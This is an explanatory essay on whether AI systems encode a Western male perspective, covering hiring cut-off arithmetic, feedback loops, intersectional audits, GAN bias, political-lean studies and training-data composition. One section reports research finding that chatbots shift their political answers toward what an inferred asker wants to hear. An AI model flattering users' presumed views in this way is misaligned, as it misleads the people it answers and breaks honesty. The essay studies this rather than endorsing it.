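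A cut-off below 40 or above 60 only adds errors, so the best one lies somewhere from 40 to 60. In that range, the errors in A are unqualified people who pass. They score between t and 60 and make up (60 − t)/100 of the group. The errors in B are qualified people who fail. They score between 40 and t and make up (t − 40)/100 of the group. Weighting each group by its size gives:

Total error = 0.9(60 − t)/100 + 0.1(t − 40)/100 = 0.5 − 0.008t

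Total error falls as t rises, so it is lowest at t = 60. There, A has no errors and the total is only 2%, but 20% of B get the wrong result, all of them qualified people the employer rejects. Since 60% of B are qualified, that is a third of B's qualified members.

| Share of A and B | Total error | At t = 40 | At t = 50 | At t = 60 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.5 − 0.008t | 18% | 10% | 2% | 60 |
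| 50% and 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | Any from 40 to 60 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.008t − 0.3 | 2% | 10% | 18% | 40 |

If the groups swap sizes, the best cut-off moves to 40. If the groups are equal in size, raising the cut-off by one point removes as many errors from A as it adds to B, so every cut-off from 40 to 60 produces the same total number of errors. But B has all of them at 60 and none at 40.

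Members of B lose out in the example even though nobody dislikes them. But errors about a minority do not always hurt its members. If the group sizes were swapped, A would be the minority and have all the errors, but those errors would give jobs to unqualified members of A. The mechanism also applies less well to women than to ethnic minorities. Women are about half the population, so minimising average error gives no reason to neglect them unless they are scarce in the data, as they may be among a firm's past engineers.

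More data in the same proportions would leave the cut-off at 60. Separate cut-offs of 60 for group A and 40 for group B would remove every error, but they would look like disparate treatment. A test on which a given score meant the same thing in both groups would allow one cut-off with no errors.

### Systems that learn from their own results

Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but police happened to make more arrests in one last year. A program that predicts crime from arrests sends more officers to that district. The additional officers make more arrests, which the program uses as further evidence of crime there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves in a mathematical model that such a program can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop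 but does not end it.

Their solution is to correct the program's inputs, which Chouldechova and Roth describe as adjusting arrest counts for the amount of policing. They caution that the correction works only as well as the model matches the real relationship between crime, policing and arrests, which is often unknown. In hiring, an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It could break the loop by sometimes hiring people the system expects to do badly, though somebody has to bear the consequences when the system's prediction is right.

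Language models can get into a similar loop, since the web they learn from contains more and more machine-written text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 professional biographies written by people. They then had the model continue the openings of real biographies and trained it on the results, repeating this for five rounds. After each round, they asked it to choose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse or physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. Their index of the gap rose from 13.18 to 15.84 after one round, when the model's score on a general-knowledge test had barely moved, and reached 19.38 by the end. The changes followed stereotypes, with accuracy shifting in women's favour for nurses and in men's favour for professors.

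The gap changed less steadily when the model wrote whole biographies after reading three examples. It rose to 18.82 after two rounds but was back to 13.45 by the fifth, as the model got worse at the task overall. Proskurina and colleagues cite work showing that including enough human-written text can prevent or limit a model's general decline. Whether this would also limit the gender gap is still unknown. A loop of this kind can strengthen an existing slant regardless of its source, so it could preserve a male perspective long after the men who wrote the original text had stopped contributing.

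### The choices behind the arithmetic

In the cut-off example, somebody chose the test, set a single cut-off and aimed to minimize average error. Feminist critics reply that these choices can reflect the perspective of whoever makes them. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) argues that an aptitude test reflects its designers' ideas of who is good for the job. A designer who grew up in group B might have asked early on whether the test measured ability or tutoring.

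The employer could also aim for something other than the lowest average error. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) considers minimising the error of whichever group has the highest error rate. In the example, this puts the cut-off at 50, where each group has 10% errors. B's error rate halves, but total error rises from 2% to 10%. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) treats the weight on each group's error as a planner's choice. Here, the best cut-off is 60 if A's errors get more than half the weight and 40 if they get less. The employer might also think it worse to reject a qualified person than to hire an unqualified one, but the cut-off would move to 40 only if they thought it more than nine times worse. Choosing between these goals is a moral decision that arithmetic can't settle, and that includes the reasonable choice to count every person's error equally.

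Kleinberg and colleagues accept much of this. They call the people who build algorithms, and the choices those people make, the "Achilles' heel" of the enterprise. They want the law to make firms keep their data and records of their choices, so that outsiders can test a system in ways they could never test a manager's mind. Part of the remaining dispute is whether technical specialists can find the problems by themselves.

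*Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that they cannot do so reliably. Explainable AI methods are meant to identify which factors drove a system's decision. Each method has to simplify the system, and each simplification hides some biases. Recognising a bias also takes knowledge of the world outside the system. For example, an American postcode can stand in for race only because housing is segregated. Huang and colleagues expect specialists with similar training to make similar simplifications and miss the same things, which is Harding's point about uniform research communities.

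Huang and colleagues built a hiring system as a demonstration. They invented 120 applicants with five characteristics: teamwork, experience, willingness to work nights, gender and race. The training data contained a strong bias against Black women and none against Black men, white women or white men. The system rejected all ten Black women, although their qualifications were on average the same as everyone else's. The average rejection rate was 72%. The researchers then applied SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each characteristic contributed to a decision. Willingness to work nights and experience appeared to be the main factors, and race and gender appeared negligible.

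SHAP had missed the bias because it adds up separate effects for race and gender, while this bias depended on the two together. Averaging over all 120 applicants then weakened the remaining signal. When Huang and colleagues averaged the results for Black women alone, race and gender stood out. An American judge made a similar mistake after General Motors dismissed every Black woman at its St Louis assembly plant in 1974. He threw out their discrimination claim because the company still employed white women and Black men.

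This is good evidence that a standard tool, used in the usual way, can miss a severe bias, but weaker evidence that specialists need outside help to find one. A plain table of rejection rates by race and sex would have drawn attention to the ten women, although ten people who each faced a 72% risk would all be rejected about 4% of the time by chance. The repair was also statistical, but the specialists needed one idea from outside, which was to look at Black women separately. Huang and colleagues take that idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of the General Motors case. Chouldechova and Roth describe newer methods that check enormous numbers of subgroups automatically, but somebody still has to decide which characteristics to include.

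The feminist reply establishes that design choices are value choices, but not that the values are Western or male. A team of Kenyan women using off-the-shelf software might well minimise average error too, because such software usually does.

### Changing the data and keeping the team

Replacing the data while keeping the team should change who loses out if the statistical account is right, but not if the team's perspective is the main cause. In June 2020, researchers argued about why PULSE, a program that turns blurred photographs into sharp ones, had given a pixelated Barack Obama the features of a white man. Clark (2020) reports in *Import AI 202* that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, blamed the data and predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the algorithm, saying that StyleGAN,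 the face generator PULSE relied on, could produce diverse faces. Andrey Kurenkov reports in *The Gradient* that Timnit Gebru objected that bias does not come only from data, and that LeCun replied that he had been talking about this particular system.

In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues ran something close to LeCun's experiment on a later version of StyleGAN. They trained it on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 80%, 50% or 20% Black, with white faces making up the rest. The generated faces had roughly the same racial proportions as the training set in each case. So LeCun's prediction was about right for the generator, though not necessarily for PULSE as a whole.

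Developers' design choices also affected the results. Developers often use a setting called truncation, which makes generated faces look better by keeping them closer to the average face. With a popular training set that was 69% white and 4% Black, strong truncation cut the share of Black faces from 4% to zero. When most of the training faces were Black, truncation favoured Black faces instead. The direction of the effect depended on which group was in the majority, as in the cut-off example, but using truncation was still a decision to accept less variety in exchange for better-looking pictures.

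The image quality ratings did not reverse, and judges rated white faces above Black ones in both real photographs and generated images. Maluleke and colleagues could not tell whether the judges, the generator or the photographs were responsible. If developers used such ratings to choose between systems, the preference for white faces could persist even if the data changed.

Even a complete reversal would not refute the whole thesis, because a perspective can also enter through the data. Developers could test for this by balancing the groups, as the engineer with the smile detector did. If the gap remains, the labels or the content of the examples may be responsible. The two accounts overlap here, because a label that records a prejudiced judgement is both a statistical fault and somebody's point of view. Researchers would then have to find out whose judgement it was and whether women in the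 same society would have judged differently.

The opposite experiment keeps the data and changes the team. Under the statistical account, the results should stay the same if the new team picks the same target and measure of error. Supporters of the thesis should expect a different team to choose a different target or measure, and an experiment with 400 engineers comes closer to testing this than any work on face generators.

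## Objections to the idea of Western male thought

Many people accept that AI systems can be biased but think "Western male thought" is the wrong name for the bias. Several philosophers, some of them feminists, doubt that Western men share a way of thinking. American conservatives, including President Donald Trump, say that developers have biased their models towards progressive views.

### Essentialism about the West and about men

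By the 1980s many feminists had stopped generalising about "all women", because such claims often fitted only white, middle-class women in rich countries. They tried to correct this by taking culture into account. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998) that this often repeated the error on a smaller scale. She later wrote in *Undoing the ‘Package Picture’ of Cultures* that writers now generalised about "Western culture", "Indian women" or "Muslim women", although the people in each group disagree about values, politics and how to live.

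"Western men" is a category of the same kind. It includes John Stuart Mill, who proposed votes for women in the British Parliament in 1867, and the members who voted against the proposal. If these men had no common way of thinking, a model cannot have absorbed one. Narayan also thinks cultural essentialism harms feminism. Demands for equality often came out of struggles against Western empires, and labelling equality a Western value makes it easier to dismiss an Indian feminist as a traitor to her culture. By this standard, McKenna and Tshuma's contrast between Western individualism and African Ubuntu needs caution too.

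The word "Western" is also unclear, because its meaning has changed over time. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a British-Ghanaian philosopher, traced these changes in *There is no such thing as western civilisation* (2016). Rudyard Kipling contrasted the West with Asia and ignored everywhere else. During the cold war, "the West" meant one side of the iron curtain. Now, Appiah notes, it often means Europe and its former colonies in North America, as opposed to Africa, Asia and Latin America. A collection of Polish newspapers from 1980 would have counted as Eastern then but might count as Western today.

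Appiah would drop the idea of the West altogether. In his BBC Radio 4 lecture, *Culture*, he argued that European humanist values belong as much to an African or Asian who adopts them as to a European. He also noted that Islamic scholars passed on much of the knowledge that people consider central to Western civilisation. The word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century mathematician who worked in Baghdad. Kubiak, in *Why is Kwame Anthony Appiah’s proposal to dismiss the concept*, replies that "the West" is too well established in the humanities and social sciences to abandon. This is a good reason for scholars to keep the term, but it does not show that the people it covers think alike.

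A better reply is that the thesis requires only a difference in averages, not a shared essence. Surveys can measure that difference once someone has listed the countries that count as Western. However, single examples then prove very little. Suppose 60% of men and 50% of women in a country agree with some statement. If a model also agrees, a random man is only 1.2 times as likely as a random woman to give the same answer. If the model gives the answer more common among men on ten unrelated questions of this kind, the ratio rises to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Critics who rely on a few striking outputs therefore need many more of them, on subjects where men and women differ.

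### Where a method comes from and whether it works

Western men devised much of the mathematics behind machine learning, but it doesn't follow that the mathematics is biased. Judging an idea by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In the example of the employer's cut-off, minimising average error is objectionable because group B bears the errors, and that would be true whoever had invented the procedure.

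The philosopher Susan Haack made a similar objection to feminist theories of knowledge in *Knowledge and Propaganda* (1993). She found the phrase "feminist epistemology" as odd as "Republican epistemology". She argued that "the woman's point of view" can mean either the way women see things or what serves women's interests. She saw no good evidence that women have insights into knowledge unavailable to men. Even if women had a distinctive style of thinking, she argued, someone would still have to show that it worked better. In her experience, both sexes find the traditional questions about knowledge very hard.

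Her distinction is useful for AI, because "Western male thought" has the same two meanings. A system's output can serve men's interests without reflecting a distinctively male way of thinking. The salary advice in Born and colleagues' experiment favours men, even if it reflects expectations that many women share.

Haack also rejected the idea that a field must represent each group in proportion to its numbers. She accepted that diverse preconceptions can help science, since one prejudice may compete with another, but objected that proportional representation assumes "all women, or all blacks, and so on, think alike". An AI company could employ as many women as men and still have staff who share one set of assumptions, if they all had the same training and kind of career.

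The objection works best for things that people can check without trusting the author. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing who wrote it, but there is no comparable check on a chatbot's advice about how to raise a child or when to contradict a boss. A language model learned such advice from text, so knowing who wrote the text helps explain the advice. Even when people can check a method, its history may suggest where to look for faults, as Soar's all-male sample did.

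Researchers could also meet Haack's demand for evidence more directly. *Fundamental Epistemology*, a critical essay on the website Butterflies and Wheels, interprets Harding as claiming that feminist inquiry will achieve goals scientists already share, such as well-supported beliefs, better than existing methods do. If that reading is right, researchers could test the claim by giving the same faulty hiring system to teams that do and don't use Harding's approach and counting the faults each team finds.

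### Sexism outside the West

Men have held most of the political and economic power in nearly every recorded society, and text from almost any of these societies could teach a model that leaders are men and carers are women. A model trained on Chinese or Arabic text might therefore be sexist in much the same way as one trained on American text. If so, a model's sexism is not evidence that its outlook is Western.

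This objection requires only that sexism is widespread, not that it is worse outside the West. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, Volpp argues that colonialism helped create the common belief that minority and Third World cultures subordinate women more than the West does. She adds that this belief hides both other forces that affect women's lives and the ways women act for themselves within male-dominated societies.

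Supporters of the thesis can reply that sexism takes different forms in different places. Suppose people in one country think of programming as men's work, while people in another think it suits women because it is done indoors and pays well. If a model writing in the second country's language keeps describing a programmer who lives there as a man, it is probably reproducing the first country's stereotype. If it follows the local stereotype, its output is still sexist, but the sexism is not Western. Born and colleagues compared their models only with American adults. Similar ratings from India and Kenya would help show whether an idea of the breadwinner is specifically American or held in many countries.

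### Caste, class and the combined effects of race and sex

Another complaint is that "Western" and "male" leave out many of the people whom AI systems harm. Researchers now test whether models favour upper-caste names, a bias that would reproduce a hierarchy that existed in India long before British rule. The web filter that removed African-American English affected men as well as women. A hiring system that penalises employment gaps can exclude a Western man who spent two years recovering from an illness.

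The main correction is intersectionality, Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 term for the way forms of discrimination combine. She likened it to an accident at a crossroads, which can involve cars from one direction or from several. She compared the General Motors case with one against Hughes Helicopters, in which the court would not let a Black woman represent all the firm's female employees because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. The Hughes Helicopters court treated Black women as too different from other women to speak for women in general, although the General Motors judge had treated them as too similar to need a separate claim.

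A hypothetical example shows why this matters for an audit. Suppose an employer receives equally good applications from four groups of the same size and uses an AI system to decide whom to hire.

| Share hired | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White applicants | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by sex and by race find no gap. Yet the employer hires Black women a third less often than white women, and it hires white men at the same low rate as Black women. An auditor who assumed that white men are always hired most often would misread these results even with the rates for each combination of race and sex.

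Intersectional audits need a lot of data. With two categories each for race, sex, class, caste, age, disability and dialect, there are 128 combinations, so 10,000 test cases would give an average of about 78 for each. Narayan's warning also applies to narrower groups, because Black women disagree with one another too. Intersectionality shows who gets hurt better than the thesis does, but it weakens the thesis as an explanation, because Western men become one combination among many and supporters have to show for each system that this combination does best.

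### The charge of progressive tilt

In his executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, Trump called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) an existential threat to reliable AI. His definition of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality. His examples include an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, and another that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races.

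The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this last requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order overlaps with the feminist case, since Trump and Haraway both object to a viewpoint that passes as neutral and both think disclosing it helps. But Trump treats intersectionality as an ideological concept, although an auditor needs at least its basic idea to find the gap in the hiring table.

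There is good evidence of a left-leaning tilt in chatbots' political answers. For the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked the models behind chatbots more than two dozen political questions. OpenAI's model made only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90%. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 made only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and presented both sides in the rest. Arya, a model the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. However, Schaul limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present both sides, and OpenAI said it could not replicate his results.

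Studies using other methods found similar results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used multi-turn role-play and scored models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. Only Grok leaned right, and its lean was not statistically significant. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real ones and found that the models tended to be left-leaning or centrist and were biased against right-conservative parties.

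However, the models' left lean depends heavily on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Asked who would send such a question without identifying themselves, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. Asked on a smaller set of questions what this person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel still regard the left lean under ordinary test conditions as real, but not as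 a fixed ideology.

This evidence counts against the claim that models voice the opinions of conservative men. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that models are Western. Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that training data tends to reflect the values of people who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD), and many such people are progressive. A developer's nationality also doesn't reliably predict a model's politics. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash for the most left-leaning score on one of Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires.

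A model's answers to political questions are also a poor guide to how it treats people. A model might endorse equal pay in a questionnaire and still recommend a lower salary for a woman. Similarly, a left-leaning answer on taxes gives no reason to expect the higher callback rates for women that some audits report.

The order was still in force in December 2026, but officials had softened much of its language. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, directed agencies to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. It kept the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" but dropped the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo expires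 in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further. Its March 2026 draft of a standard contract clause named DEI as a forbidden dogma, but the June draft dropped the reference, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version also leaves out the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factually. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 19 October as the effective date, with formal rulemaking to follow. A day later, the Pentagon issued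 its own contract templates and reminded its buyers that compliance with the order is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Nobody has said clearly what counts as ideological. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that the term "could mean very different things to different people". Murray-Rust and colleagues make the same complaint about "bias".

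The US government's America.gov chatbot, launched on 29 September 2026, at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it then stopped answering some political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers and others got refusals. If officials did step in, they changed the chatbot's apparent politics within about a day, far too quickly to have trained a new model on different data.

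### A perspective as a position in institutions

Defenders of the thesis answer most of these objections by saying that "dominant perspective" refers to a position in institutions, not a trait of men's minds. The philosopher Linda Alcoff developed a similar idea in *Cultural Feminism Versus Post-Structuralism* (1988). She thought feminists needed the concept of woman but could not define it by what women are like. She instead defined it by women's position relative to other people and institutions, much as the strength of a chess piece depends on where the other pieces stand.

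On this view, a manager might read an employment gap as a lack of commitment because the firm rewards unbroken careers. The firm may have started doing so when most of its employees were men whose wives looked after the children. A woman promoted to manager could learn to read gaps the same way, as could a manager in Nairobi who works for an American company. The perspective is "Western" and "male" because of who built the institution and whose life it suits. This explains how women could have helped to write Cyc's common sense without changing the perspective it reflected, and it doesn't require all Western men to share that perspective.

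This version can be made to fit any result. Supporters can say that a model reflects male power if it favours men, the company's concern for its reputation if it favours women, and the views of the professional class if it leans left. To make a prediction, they have to say in advance which institution they mean and what kind of person that institution treats as normal.

Critics who think bias depends on who controls a system can predict that replacing men with women in the same jobs, with the same targets, will change the system very little. They should expect a larger effect from changing who sets the targets or who can reject the finished system. Supporters who think the problem lies in how men think should expect replacing the men to make a large difference even if the targets stay the same.

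If the institutional version of the thesis is right, the advice a model gives when it has no information about the asker should also be closest to the advice it gives an American man. Researchers could test this by asking about pay, health or family without saying who wants the advice, then repeating the question for a man and a woman from the United States, India and Kenya. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment used this design but varied the asker's politics instead of their sex or country. When the asker was not described, the answers were much closer to those for a progressive Democrat than to those for a conservative Republican. The models did seem to answer as if a particular kind of person were asking, but that person was an academic or a pollster, who could as easily be a woman as a man.

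## Whose words, pictures and ratings AI systems learn from

Supporters of the thesis usually start by arguing that Western men produced most of the training data. Researchers can check part of this, because a program can detect a web page's language. The writer's sex and nationality are much harder to find out, and many of the available figures are old or cover only one website.

### How much of the web is in English

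Common Crawl, an American non-profit, copies more than two billion web pages about once a month and gives the copies away. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published from 2019 to 2023, which found that developers had trained at least 64% of them on filtered versions of its collection. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that 40.6% of the pages were mainly in English in July 2026. Turkish had 1.3%, Persian 0.7% and Arabic slightly less.

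Other counts differ because they measure something else. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, but a site with ten pages counts as much as one with a million. OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, using a program designed to allow for sites that publish in several languages. The lower figure may describe the web better, but Common Crawl's own proportion is more relevant here because a model learns from the pages a crawler collected.

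English has far more pages in Common Crawl than its number of speakers would suggest, but so do some other languages. The last column of this table shows each language's share of Common Crawl divided by its share of the world's speakers, using figures from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

| Language | Share of speakers | Share of pages | Pages relative to speakers |
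|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | 3.7 |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 3.6 |
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 3.1% | 6.5% | 2.1 |
| French | 3.8% | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2 |

Japanese ranks above English, and Russian above French, so the ranking does not divide neatly between the West and everyone else. A country's wealth and how early its people went online probably explain more of the ranking than whether it is Western.

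Language is also a poor guide to where a writer lives. Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines, makes up only 0.010% of Common Crawl, which *M-GATE* (2026) attributes to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. The English total includes pages by Filipinos, Nigerians and Indians. Web addresses give some indication of location. In Common Crawl's figures for early 2026, 29.7% of pages had a European ending such as .de or .uk, 8.9% an Asian one and 0.6% an African one. That is about one page with an African ending for every 49 with a European one, although Africa has roughly twice as many people as Europe. The most common European ending was Russia's .ru. Another 45% of pages ended in .com or .net, which don't indicate location.

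A growing share of web pages has no human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many pages in Common Crawl contain text that AI wrote or edited. In August 2026, the rate for bilingual pages was 0.61 times the rate for English-only pages, a gap of 12.7 percentage points, which implies that the English-only rate was roughly a third. As this share grows, counting human authors will become less informative, although machine-written text can preserve the slant of earlier human text, as it did in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment with biographies.

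### What developers keep

Developers filter the web before they train on it, and they have become less open about what the filtered data contains. OpenAI published a breakdown of GPT-3's training data by language in 2020, and English made up about 92.65%, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). Meta published a similar breakdown for Llama 2 in 2023, with English at 89.7%. But OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's data, and Meta's main figure for Llama 3 was that 8% of the training text was multilingual. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) notes that the reports on Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models also omit detailed statistics. The Allen Institute for AI and the Japanese project LLM-jp, however, have released their training text.

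Takase and Honda worked around the secrecy by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and detecting the language of each. They assumed that a model produces languages in about the same proportions as its training data. In this table, the figures for Common Crawl come from a sample of actual pages, and the rest are estimates.

| Source | English | Chinese | Japanese | Russian |
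|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| LLM-jp-3 (LLM-jp) | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

When Takase and Honda tried the method on two sizes of Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with Meta's published ranking at 0.77 and 0.80. These correlations are evidence that the method puts languages in roughly the right order, but not that each percentage is correct. The estimate for Llama 3.1 does fit Meta's figure of 8% multilingual text.

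If the estimates are roughly right, developers' choices add a great deal to the dominance of English. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl but makes up very little of the models' estimated training data. Chinese and Japanese developers add text in their own languages but still use mostly English. They have a practical reason. Takase and Honda found that scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge tests depend mainly on the total amount of training, whatever the language, so a developer competing on such tests gains little by looking for more text in Persian, for example.

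Some filters remove other languages entirely. When Leon-Leee asked on the data-sharing site Hugging Face what languages one open training set contained (*about language distribution*), its makers replied that they had discarded every Common Crawl page their detector did not classify as English. Detectors can also mistake English for another language. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) reports that existing software labelled an English reference to an article about Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. An English-only filter that made this mistake would discard some English text from outside the West.

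Quality filters can favour one class of writer. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to prefer pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this kind of filter and applied it to American high-school newspapers. It tended to score newspapers higher when they came from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Because all the newspapers were American, these differences reflect class and location within a Western country.

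Translation changes the language of a text but not the origin of its ideas. Mortazavi and colleagues list two large Persian collections of translated text, one of 554,621 lines of film subtitles and one of about a million sentence pairs, mainly from translated literature. Persian subtitles for a Hollywood film add to the amount of Persian text, but the story is still American. Adding translated text can therefore make a training set more multilingual without adding many new points of view.

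American usage dominates the English text that AI systems learn from. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and counted them in six collections of training text. American forms made up between 73% and 87% of the matches. In 21 public datasets for fine-tuning, they made up 76% of 28.9 million matches, and 81% in the data on preferences and safety. Nayeem and Rafiei treat an even split as neutral, which is debatable because the United States has about 83% of the two countries' combined population. Measured against population, American English is not over-represented. The case for over-representation is stronger once we count the many people in India, Nigeria and elsewhere who learn British conventions at school. The finding concerns American influence relative to British, and both countries are Western.

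### Who wrote, chose and rated the material

There is less evidence on sex. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) say that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male, but they cite sources from 2013 and 2011. The Reddit source is a Pew Research Center survey in which 6% of American internet users said they used the site, and men were about twice as likely as women to say so. More recent surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, have still found that about four-fifths or more of editors are men. Reddit reported in late 2024 that slightly under half of its daily users were in the United States.

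Reddit users influenced OpenAI's early models mainly by choosing text that other people had written. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For GPT-3, pages chosen this way made up about 4% of the available text, but OpenAI used them so often that they supplied 22% of the training mix. A largely male and American group strongly influenced what counted as good writing, although women wrote many of the pages. This group's influence supports the composition claim better than a count of authors would, provided that men and women link to different things.

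The best-known count of training pictures by country is for ImageNet, where a large share come from the United States. Newer collections are far larger, and developers take most of the pictures from the web, often without recording which country they came from. ImageNet's proportions are therefore good evidence about systems trained on it but only a rough guide to current image generators.

The people who rate AI answers do not fit the claim of a Western male perspective well. In 2022, OpenAI surveyed the contractors who had rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who replied, half were men and 44% were women. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%. The survey is small and old, and the raters followed OpenAI's instructions, so their nationality may have had little effect on which answers they preferred. Still, the results are a reason not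 to assume that an American company's raters are mostly American.

### From the data to the output

Spelling is a simple way to test whether an imbalance in training data carries through to a model's output. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models usually wrote American English when a request did not specify a variety. Asking for British English shifted the spelling and vocabulary but did not always make British forms the majority. All ten models they tested for this also assigned a lower probability to the British version of a sentence than to the American one, even when both had the same number of tokens. The imbalance therefore probably carries through, though a preference for American spelling does not amount to a worldview.

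Takase and Honda found that, across the models in their study, scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training in Japanese specifically. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.5% on a Japanese quiz, while a version that other developers had trained further on Japanese text scored 65.5%. Sarashina 2.2, a Japanese model with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 68.2%, compared with 48.4% for Qwen 2.5, which has 32 billion.

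This comparison comes close to the experiment needed to test the transmission claim, in which only the data changes, but the developers of the Japanese version of Llama also fine-tuned it themselves. The comparison also measures a model's knowledge rather than its values. A model could answer every question about Japanese festivals correctly and still follow American norms when advising a user in Osaka on when to contradict a boss.

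### Women online are younger than women at work

Research on how models learn ideas about men and women began with embedding models, which turn words into lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that one such model, trained on Google News, completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found that embeddings linked men's names with careers and women's names with family. They also found that the more strongly a model linked an occupation with women, the more women worked in it, with a correlation of 0.90. One could therefore argue that the models had learned an accurate description of an unequal society.

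Guilbeault and colleagues found that women appear younger than men on the internet, a stereotype for which this defence fails. In the American workforce, men and women are about the same age on average. Occupations with more women don't have younger workers either. In 2023, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

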